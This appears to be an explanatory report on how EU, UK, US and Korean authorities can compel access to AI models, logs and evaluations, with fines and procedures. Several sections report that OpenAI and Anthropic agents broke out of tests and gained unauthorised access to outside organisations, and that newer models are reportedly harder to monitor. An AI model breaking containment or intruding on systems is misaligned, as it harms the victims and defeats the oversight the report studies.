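The first item doesn't cover the duties in Article 55, which include security. Suppose the AI Office reads a provider's answers and concludes that the provider's security is too weak. It cannot order better security under the first item, and it cannot use the second until it has evaluated the model. It could restrict the model under the third, which doesn't mention an evaluation, but that is a drastic response to a problem the provider could fix. An evaluation is therefore the legal route to ordering a specific safety improvement, which gives the AI Office a reason to demand access even when the documents have already convinced it of the problem.

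If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 94 gives model providers the same general procedural rights as vendors, which normally include 10 working days to comment on a planned measure.

Article 101 allows fines for breaching the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a requested measure and failing to give access for an evaluation. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation can bring a fine "on its own", whatever the evaluation would have found.

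The maximum fine is the same for all four. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A provider that refuses access therefore risks as large a fine as one that breaks the underlying rule, although the Commission must consider gravity and duration and would presumably fine a short refusal less. For AI systems, the ceiling for misleading replies to the AI Office is lower, at 1% of turnover.

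The AI Office may have less leverage over a model provider that stalls. In cases about AI systems, it can impose daily penalties until the company complies. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set amounts, but as adopted it only empowers the Commission to impose fines, so a provider could argue that daily penalties have no legal basis in cases about models.

### Proceedings that can lead to a fine

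The implementing regulation sets out how the Commission opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission can request information, demand access and ask for measures before it opens proceedings, so opening them signals that it is now considering a penalty, rather than that it has begun to investigate.

Article 5 also allows the Commission to take interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The article sets no maximum duration for these measures. The first provider to face one may well contest its legal basis, because the 2024 text of the Act doesn't mention interim measures for models and directs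 the Commission only to set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards.

If the Commission intends to fine a provider, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons. The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. Annexes that contain only evidence don't count towards this limit, so the provider can attach lengthy test results but must fit its argument within the 50 pages.

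The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only after it has received the preliminary findings. It then receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has engaged and named to the Commission can also see the other documents, without redactions. These advisers may not be employees of the provider, and they may not pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must tell the Commission.

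The arrangement protects third parties, such as a rival lab that answered questions about its own practices or a company whose systems an AI agent broke into. But it makes the defence harder, because the engineers who know the model best cannot read the unredacted evidence. The outside team has one week to ask for a version of a document that it can show the client, and the Commission will agree only in exceptional cases. The Commission can also withhold a document from the outside team, again only in exceptional cases. The Commission's internal papers and those of the Scientific Panel stay closed to everyone, though the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

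Companies that supply documents have to justify their claims of confidentiality, document by document if the Commission asks. If they don't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. When it rejects a claim, the company has a week to object.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by decision. If a company that builds on the model complained, the Commission must hear that company first. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave wrong or misleading answers, or if the systemic risks from the model change significantly. The last ground seems well suited to AI models, since a provider can update a model soon after the case closes.

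The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period starts when the breach ends. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a dialogue restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If a breach ended in July 2026, a request sent in October 2026 would move the deadline from July 2031 to October 2031, and further steps could extend it to July 2036. The regulation does not oblige the Commission to finish an investigation sooner. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

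### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

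Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions to Euractiv that week. The Commission asked how the most advanced labs protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give to external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

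The safety questions seem to have gone to a smaller group. Virkkunen said not every provider had received them, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. She named no companies in August, but in October she told European news agencies that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)).

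The question about external evaluators may be especially useful. If a lab's answer shows that outsiders never had more than a few days of API access, the AI Office has a reason to call the lab's evidence insufficient. If outsiders had deeper access, the lab will find it hard to argue that it cannot give the AI Office the same.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026). Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission was by then in talks with both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

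*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes two speeches that Virkkunen gave on the subject in October. On 9 October, opening the Scientific Panel's special meeting, she said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics, including security and, as part of that, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, but did not name the companies. Since these topics match the ones she had given in August, both speeches probably describe the August requests.

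On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising the article, adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, so it sent formal requests. Inadequate replies to those requests would allow an evaluation on the first ground in Article 92. The insufficiency of the voluntary documents alone does not, because that ground concerns information gathered under Article 91.

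The questions about the incidents are more specific than the August ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter, dated 24 November, describes these as requests for additional information, but Bloomberg dates the requests about the break-ins to October, so it is unclear whether the companies received one round of such questions or two.

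### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development work on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Both incidents happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market. If the exemption covers everything that happened, the Commission may have no infringement to investigate.

Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thinks legislators never foresaw agents escaping from a test, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent got out. The Act's definition of a "general-purpose AI model" supports him, because Article 3(63) excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before its release. On a literal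 reading, a model in testing is not yet the kind of model the Commission supervises.

The Commission partly agrees. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Virkkunen has also called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

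The comparison is persuasive as policy, since a break-in harms its victims whether or not the model had been released, but it fits the Act's text less well. Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market or put it into service, not on whether the model has affected the market. The article does contain an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

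Article 55 offers the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and the reference to development would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. Shortly before the powers took effect, Virkkunen likewise said that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission is considering this argument.

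The two sides can be partly reconciled. Once a company releases a model, it must be able to show that it assessed the risks, including those from development, and what happened in testing is evidence of whether it did. The Commission could then ask about an escape during testing without punishing the test itself. On this reading, its requests for information have a fairly strong legal basis for any model that has since come onto the market.

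Access to the model is harder to justify. Article 92 allows evaluation of a "general-purpose AI model", and a model that was never released may not meet the definition. The AI Office could demand access to the released version, but the provider may have trained it further since the incident, or may have run the test without safeguards that the public version has. If the provider never released the earlier version, the AI Office might have to study the incident from records alone.

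The break-ins came before 2 August 2026, when Article 101 began to apply. The duties already existed, but a company could also object that the EU cannot fine conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission could avoid this objection by showing that a failing, such as a poor risk assessment, continued after that date.

### Where the cases stand

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

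No access decision under Article 92 is publicly known, and the spokesperson's statement seems to rule one out for OpenAI and Anthropic up to that point. If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it can consult the Board and then demand access without waiting for formal proceedings.

In the nearest precedent, Anthropic voluntarily agreed in June 2026 to share its Mythos model with the EU, which had sought access for months (The Next Web). Virkkunen had pointed out that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models (Pisonero Hernández). The Commission could now set a deadline for the same request and fine a company that missed it.

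In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU must be able to verify what providers declare about matters such as computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

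The AI Office may not yet be ready to do much of that testing itself. According to the headline of Pisonero Hernández's article, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and in July Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, aiming to have it operational by 2027. An access decision before then would probably depend heavily on outside experts.

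## Access powers outside the AI Act

Authorities can also get access to AI systems under laws with other purposes, and some governments test models under agreements with developers. These routes differ in what triggers access, what the authority can demand, who does the testing and what consequences a company faces if it refuses.

Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets data protection authorities in the EU order a company to provide information, audit it and gain access to its premises and equipment. If a rejected job applicant complains about a hiring tool, the authority can use these powers because the tool processes personal data. It doesn't have to show that the tool is high-risk or wait for the AI Act's high-risk rules to apply in December 2027. A company that denies access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is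 higher. The powers cover only personal data, such as CVs and candidate scores, so they don't extend to matters such as a model's skill at hacking.

Italy's data protection authority used these powers against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. It asked what personal data the company's chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Two days after sending its questions, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

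### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, covers AI that forms part of an online service, such as the recommender system that chooses which posts a user sees. The Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The Commission's powers under the Digital Services Act, in the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, resemble those the AI Office later received for AI systems. Under Article 67, the Commission can seek information by simple request or binding decision from the platform, its auditors and any other business that may know about a suspected infringement. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter premises, copy records, question staff and demand access to algorithms and explanations of them. They can also bring outside experts.

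Under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order a platform to open its databases and algorithms, and to keep documents, so that it can monitor compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach or try other checks first, whereas a national authority must try other checks before it can see source code under the AI Act.

The DSA sets lower fines for refusal than the AI Act does. A platform that defies an inspection or an Article 72 order risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover, compared with up to 3% for a model provider that blocks an evaluation under the AI Act. The Commission can add daily penalties if a platform ignores a binding information request or resists an inspection, but not if it defies an Article 72 order, which Article 76 does not list. If a platform refused to open its algorithms under Article 72, the Commission would therefore do better to order an inspection,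 which covers the same algorithms and can be enforced with daily penalties.

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission or the national Digital Services Coordinator can, without opening an investigation, demand data to check compliance and require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. A coordinator can also require the platform to give data to vetted researchers studying systemic risks in the EU. The detailed procedure for these researchers has been in force since 29 October 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Digital Services Act*. The platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

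### The Commission's demands to X

The Commission opened its first formal DSA proceedings in December 2023, against the social network X. On 17 January 2025 it made three demands about X's recommender system, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system* sets out:

- Hand over detailed internal documentation on the system by 15 February.
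- Keep internal documents about planned changes to the recommender algorithms from 17 January until 31 December 2025.
- Give access to technical interfaces, including X's commercial API, so that officials could examine content directly.

X wrote the documentation, so the Commission needed something to check it against. An API lets officials collect posts and see how far they spread, but they would need the internal documents to learn why the algorithm promoted a given post. The retention order addressed the risk that X would change the algorithm during the investigation and leave no record of the old one.

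Nearly two years later, the Commission does not appear to have announced any finding on X's recommender. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches, its first penalty under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the main breaches as paid checkmarks that mislead users about who is verified and an advertising archive that is hard to search. X had also obstructed researchers' access to public data.

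The European Commission gathered the evidence for that fine using fairly mild powers. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) lists six requests for information to X, none of them binding. The Commission also interviewed people, requested information from others and ran its own tests of X's public interface. The decision's account of the procedure mentions no inspection. Almost 26 months passed between the first request and the fine.

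Much of that time was spent on X's right to defend itself. In August 2024 X's outside advisers had five working days to read the unredacted file in a room at the Commission, an arrangement much like the one that now applies to model providers under the AI Act. They then asked for versions of the documents that X could read. The Commission released 33 documents, later rejected all but one of the advisers' requests, and extended the deadline for X's reply from 9 August to 26 September. X complained that the process breached its rights. X and its owner, Elon Musk, have since appealed against the fine to the EU's General Court, according to The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*. If the court rules on access to the file, the ruling will probably matter for AI Act cases too.

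The fine led X to draw up a plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, followed by an independent audit. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because its audit measures were weak, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

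Meanwhile the case had expanded to include X's chatbot, Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Commission had sent X questions about the risks of AI-generated content in March 2024, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. A regulator that relies on a company's risk assessments can easily miss a product they omit.

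In January 2026 the Commission extended the retention order to Grok documents until the end of the year (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). It then opened a new investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced Grok's risks before adding it to the platform, and widened the recommender investigation (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle treated the Grok investigation as undecided on 3 December 2026, so the Commission will have to extend the retention order again within weeks to keep the documents protected.

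Outsiders cannot tell whether X fully complied with the January 2025 demands. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) calls DSA enforcement largely opaque because the Commission publishes few legal documents about its methods, sources and results. Still, the powers can lead to a case about a recommender system. In November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed breaches the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes" (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

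### Using DSA evidence in an AI Act case

Grok now falls under both laws. The DSA governs how X assesses the risks of adding the chatbot to its platform, and the AI Act's new ban applies to AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images. The AI Office would presumably want to see the Grok documents that X is keeping for the DSA investigation.

Under recital 32 of the 2026 amendment, however, it needs X's agreement to use them. The recital, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, also makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI on very large platforms. DSA officials may ask for the AI Office's opinion during that assessment. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act, which matters in a case like Grok's, where the DSA risk reports did not cover the system.

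The DSA's own limit on reusing information is narrower. Article 79(5) restricts the use of information from requests, interviews and inspections, but it does not mention Article 72, which covers orders to open an algorithm. On a literal reading, the Commission could reuse what it learned from such an order. X would argue that recital 32 covers all information, and the Commission would reply that recitals are not binding on their own.

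The AI Office can probably avoid a dispute over reusing documents obtained under another law by requesting them again under the AI Act. In *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from one investigation as evidence in another, but could open a new inquiry to verify what it had learned. If the same reasoning applies here, the AI Office would lose time but could still obtain the evidence, provided that the company still has the documents. A DSA retention order can help ensure that it does.

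### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 gives the communications regulator Ofcom broad powers over search engines and services where users share content. A chatbot that interacts with only one user at a time and does not search the web may fall outside the Act as Parliament passed it.

Under section 100, Ofcom can demand any information it needs for its online safety work, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. With at least seven days' notice, it can also require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, how the company's systems and algorithms work, including during a test or demonstration. The company operates the system, so Ofcom never has to hold the code or users' data. This is cheaper and safer than handing over the software, but the company knows when Ofcom is watching and can prepare. Ofcom can also commission a report from an outside expert, and it has separate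 powers to carry out audits and enter premises.

A company that ignores an information notice from Ofcom faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and may be prosecuted. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who becomes personally liable if it fails to comply. These penalties are less effective against companies with no presence in the UK. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the US forum 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day, for ignoring its requests. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

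The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, can carry out compulsory audits by sending an "assessment notice" under the Data Protection Act 2018. Its staff can then enter premises, examine documents and equipment, interview employees and observe how the company processes personal data. The ICO can fine a company that refuses up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

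The ICO often gets access without using its power to order an audit. In 2024 it published the results of voluntary audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and that some let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part. Knowing that the ICO could have ordered an audit probably made the companies more willing to take part.

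The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to AI models. It tests the most advanced models, often before release, with their developers' permission. Several developers agreed to government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had not given the institute access before release. Access improved later that year, when Anthropic and OpenAI let the institute test new models before launch. Since 2024, the UK government has promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but no law giving the institute a right of access appears to have passed by late 2026.

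The UK's strongest legal powers and most specialised testers are therefore in different bodies. Ofcom can compel a platform to demonstrate its algorithm but has no general right to inspect frontier models. The institute can test those models in depth, but only on terms the developer accepts.

### Federal testing in the United States

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under new terms, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

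CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. The announcement mentions no penalty for developers that refuse.

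President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 extended the same approach. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The government cannot use the review to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finalised the detailed framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the government has asked for or what happens if a developer offers less.

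A compulsory scheme exists only as a proposal. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. They could not release a model without taking part, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

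### State laws and older federal powers

California and New York require developers to report to officials but do not give officials a right to test models. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, places its strictest requirements on developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

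Some reports required by California's SB 53 go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This duty is unusual because it covers models before release, and it is unclear how far the EU's AI Act does so. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and could presumably use ordinary subpoenas to investigate one, but officials otherwise depend on the developer's own account.

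New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In a December 2025 executive order, the President directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which puts both laws at some risk.

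Car makers have had a stricter reporting duty since 2021. Under a standing order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or certain driver-assistance systems, was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Since an amendment in June 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes. The crash itself triggers the duty, so NHTSA doesn't have to suspect a defect. It can follow up a report with detailed questions or a formal investigation.

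In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. NHTSA could establish the omission because the Cruise car had recorded the crash on video. An omission from an AI developer's incident report may be harder to catch if nobody else has a record of the incident.

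The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate almost any company for deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. Its civil investigative demands can require documents, written answers, physical items and testimony. In November 2023 it authorised staff to use these demands in AI investigations over the next ten years. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

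The FTC cannot fine a company that ignores a civil investigative demand. It has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company is in contempt only if it defies the court's order. The demands are also better suited to obtaining records than to testing live systems. A company must produce its test results, but the law has no specific provision on FTC staff running new tests on a model.

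### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT demand materials from an AI company, or send officials to investigate, if the ministry finds or suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint about one. The duties include telling users they are dealing with AI, managing the risks of very large models and applying safeguards to "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring. Officials may enter the company's offices and examine its books, documents and other items.

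The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. Ignoring that order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Article 43 does not clearly set a fine for refusing the investigation itself, and the ministry has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year. For a global AI company, the prospect of a public order probably matters more than the fine. Article 40 does not mention source code, weights or outside testers.

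### Voluntary and compulsory access compared

Voluntary access has so far produced more model testing than compulsory access. CAISI has carried out 40 evaluations, while no access decision under the AI Act is publicly known, though the EU has had the power to make one only since August. Voluntary agreements can also cover unreleased models, whereas the EU would face a dispute over whether the AI Act applies to them. A willing developer can supply a version without safeguards and engineers who know how to get the best performance from it, while a developer under compulsion is more likely to have its lawyers work out the least it must provide.

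The speed advantage of voluntary testing is smaller than the X case suggests. The Commission gave X 29 days to produce documents about its recommender system, about as long as the US government now requests to test a model. The Commission spent most of the 26 months before the fine on analysis and hearing X's defence. Voluntary testers avoid that delay largely because they don't impose penalties. If CAISI found a serious danger and the developer disagreed, another authority would have to start a legal case from the beginning.

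The weakness of agreements is that the company decides what to offer. It can shorten the testing period, leave the agreement, or withhold a model, as OpenAI did in the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. The companies that sign may also be the ones with the least to fear from testing. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether the US scheme offers developers enough in return for access. A lack of incentives would matter most to a developer that expects bad results.

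Governments can change the terms too. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI plan, and emphasized national security in its announcement. A later government could narrow the tests again or drop them. The public would have little way of knowing, because the terms of a voluntary scheme can go unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

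Compulsory powers worked poorly against 4chan, which has no UK assets for Ofcom to seize. These powers also depend on the authority having staff who can use what it obtains. If a developer publishes a model's weights, both kinds of access are largely unnecessary for testing the model itself. In 2025, for example, CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and evaluated them.

The best arrangement is probably voluntary testing backed by a power to compel access if a company refuses, as in the ICO's recruitment audits. Routine tests can then stay quick and cooperative. The Commission was about to gain the power to demand access, which may have helped persuade Anthropic to share Mythos with the EU in June 2026, although Anthropic could have agreed for other reasons.

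The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Route | What triggers access | What the authority can demand | Who tests | If the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR (EU) | Complaint or own initiative | Information, audits, premises and equipment | Data protection authority | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Monitoring or suspected breach by a very large platform | Documents, algorithms, databases, inspections | Commission or its experts; vetted researchers can study data | Up to 1% of turnover; daily penalties for some refusals |
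| Online Safety Act (UK) | Ofcom needs the information for its work | Information, live view of tests, audits | Company while Ofcom watches, or an outside expert | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue; possible prosecution |
| Data Protection Act (UK) | ICO decides to check compliance | Documents, equipment, interviews, observation | ICO | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Agreement with the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | The institute | No penalty |
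| CAISI agreements and June 2026 order (US) | Agreement, usually before a release | Whatever the developer agrees to, often with safeguards reduced | CAISI and other agencies | No known penalty |
| SB 53 (California) | New model, incident or regular report | Published framework, incident reports, risk summaries | Developer or evaluators it chooses | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Legal duty to publish; incident | Safety protocols, incident reports | Developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
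| NHTSA standing order (US) | Crash with automation active | Crash reports, then follow-up questions | Company reports; NHTSA can investigate | Civil penalties or court action |
| FTC investigative demand (US) | Investigation into unfair or deceptive conduct | Documents, answers, items, testimony | No specific testing power | Court order, then contempt |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Suspected breach or complaint | Materials, entry to offices | Ministry officials investigate | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a later corrective order |

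## Obtaining logs and checking performance figures

A right to see a system's records is of little use if the company never made them or has deleted or altered them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in logging and requires companies to keep the logs. It contains almost nothing on how an authority can tell whether a log is genuine.

These duties start only with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring after sale and incident reports, have formally applied since August 2026 because the 2026 amendment did not postpone their chapter. But they concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they too begin when the rules that classify systems as high-risk start.

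### What a high-risk system must record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. For most systems, the article does not say which fields the logs must contain. The vendor of a hiring tool could log the time of each request and any errors, leave out the scores, and argue that it had complied. An authority would answer that nobody can monitor the tool without the scores.

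Only remote biometric identification systems have a minimum list. An example is a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use;
- the database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

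With these fields, an authority can check every match and count how many pointed to the wrong person. It cannot work out how often the system missed someone on the watchlist, because the fields do not cover images that produced no match. It also cannot calculate false alarms per face scanned, because the fields do not include the total number of faces.

Two draft standards should fill in the detail for other systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 comes from CEN, the European standards body. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In June 2026 Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had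 reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. CEN's catalogue lists mid-2027 as the publication date for both, about six months before the rules for hiring tools start, which leaves vendors little time to redesign their logs.

The European draft is more demanding than the article. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log containing only times and error messages would not meet this definition.

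CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, would also require the technical documentation to explain how the provider chose which events to log, how accurate the timestamps are, how the log is structured and what happens when its memory fills up. An authority should ask for this description before it asks for the log, since the log's codes may be unreadable without it. Early logs will probably lack fields that investigators later want because, as the draft also acknowledges, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running.

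### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national law can set a different period, and data protection law in particular may shorten it. The provider must keep the technical file for ten years. Two years after a launch, an authority could therefore have the provider's test report but no record of how the system performed in its first year.

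Six months is a short time to keep logs, given the kind of harm these systems cause. A job applicant may need several rejections before suspecting the software, and a complaint then takes time to reach someone who can act on it. CEN's European draft would help where the harm is irreversible, by requiring logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If an emergency call ends in a death, that could mean keeping the record until an inquiry has established the cause.

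Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority access to the logs the provider controls, if the authority makes a reasoned request. A provider outside the EU must empower its EU representative to do the same. The Act has no equivalent provision for deployers, who have only a general duty to cooperate, so the authority relies on its ordinary power to demand documents to get their logs.

Whoever runs the software will usually control the logs, but the Act doesn't define "control". A vendor whose logs sit in a customer's cloud account may say that it doesn't control them, while the customer says that it cannot read them. The simplest response is to send both companies the same request. If both have a copy, the authority can also compare them.

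### Where performance figures come from

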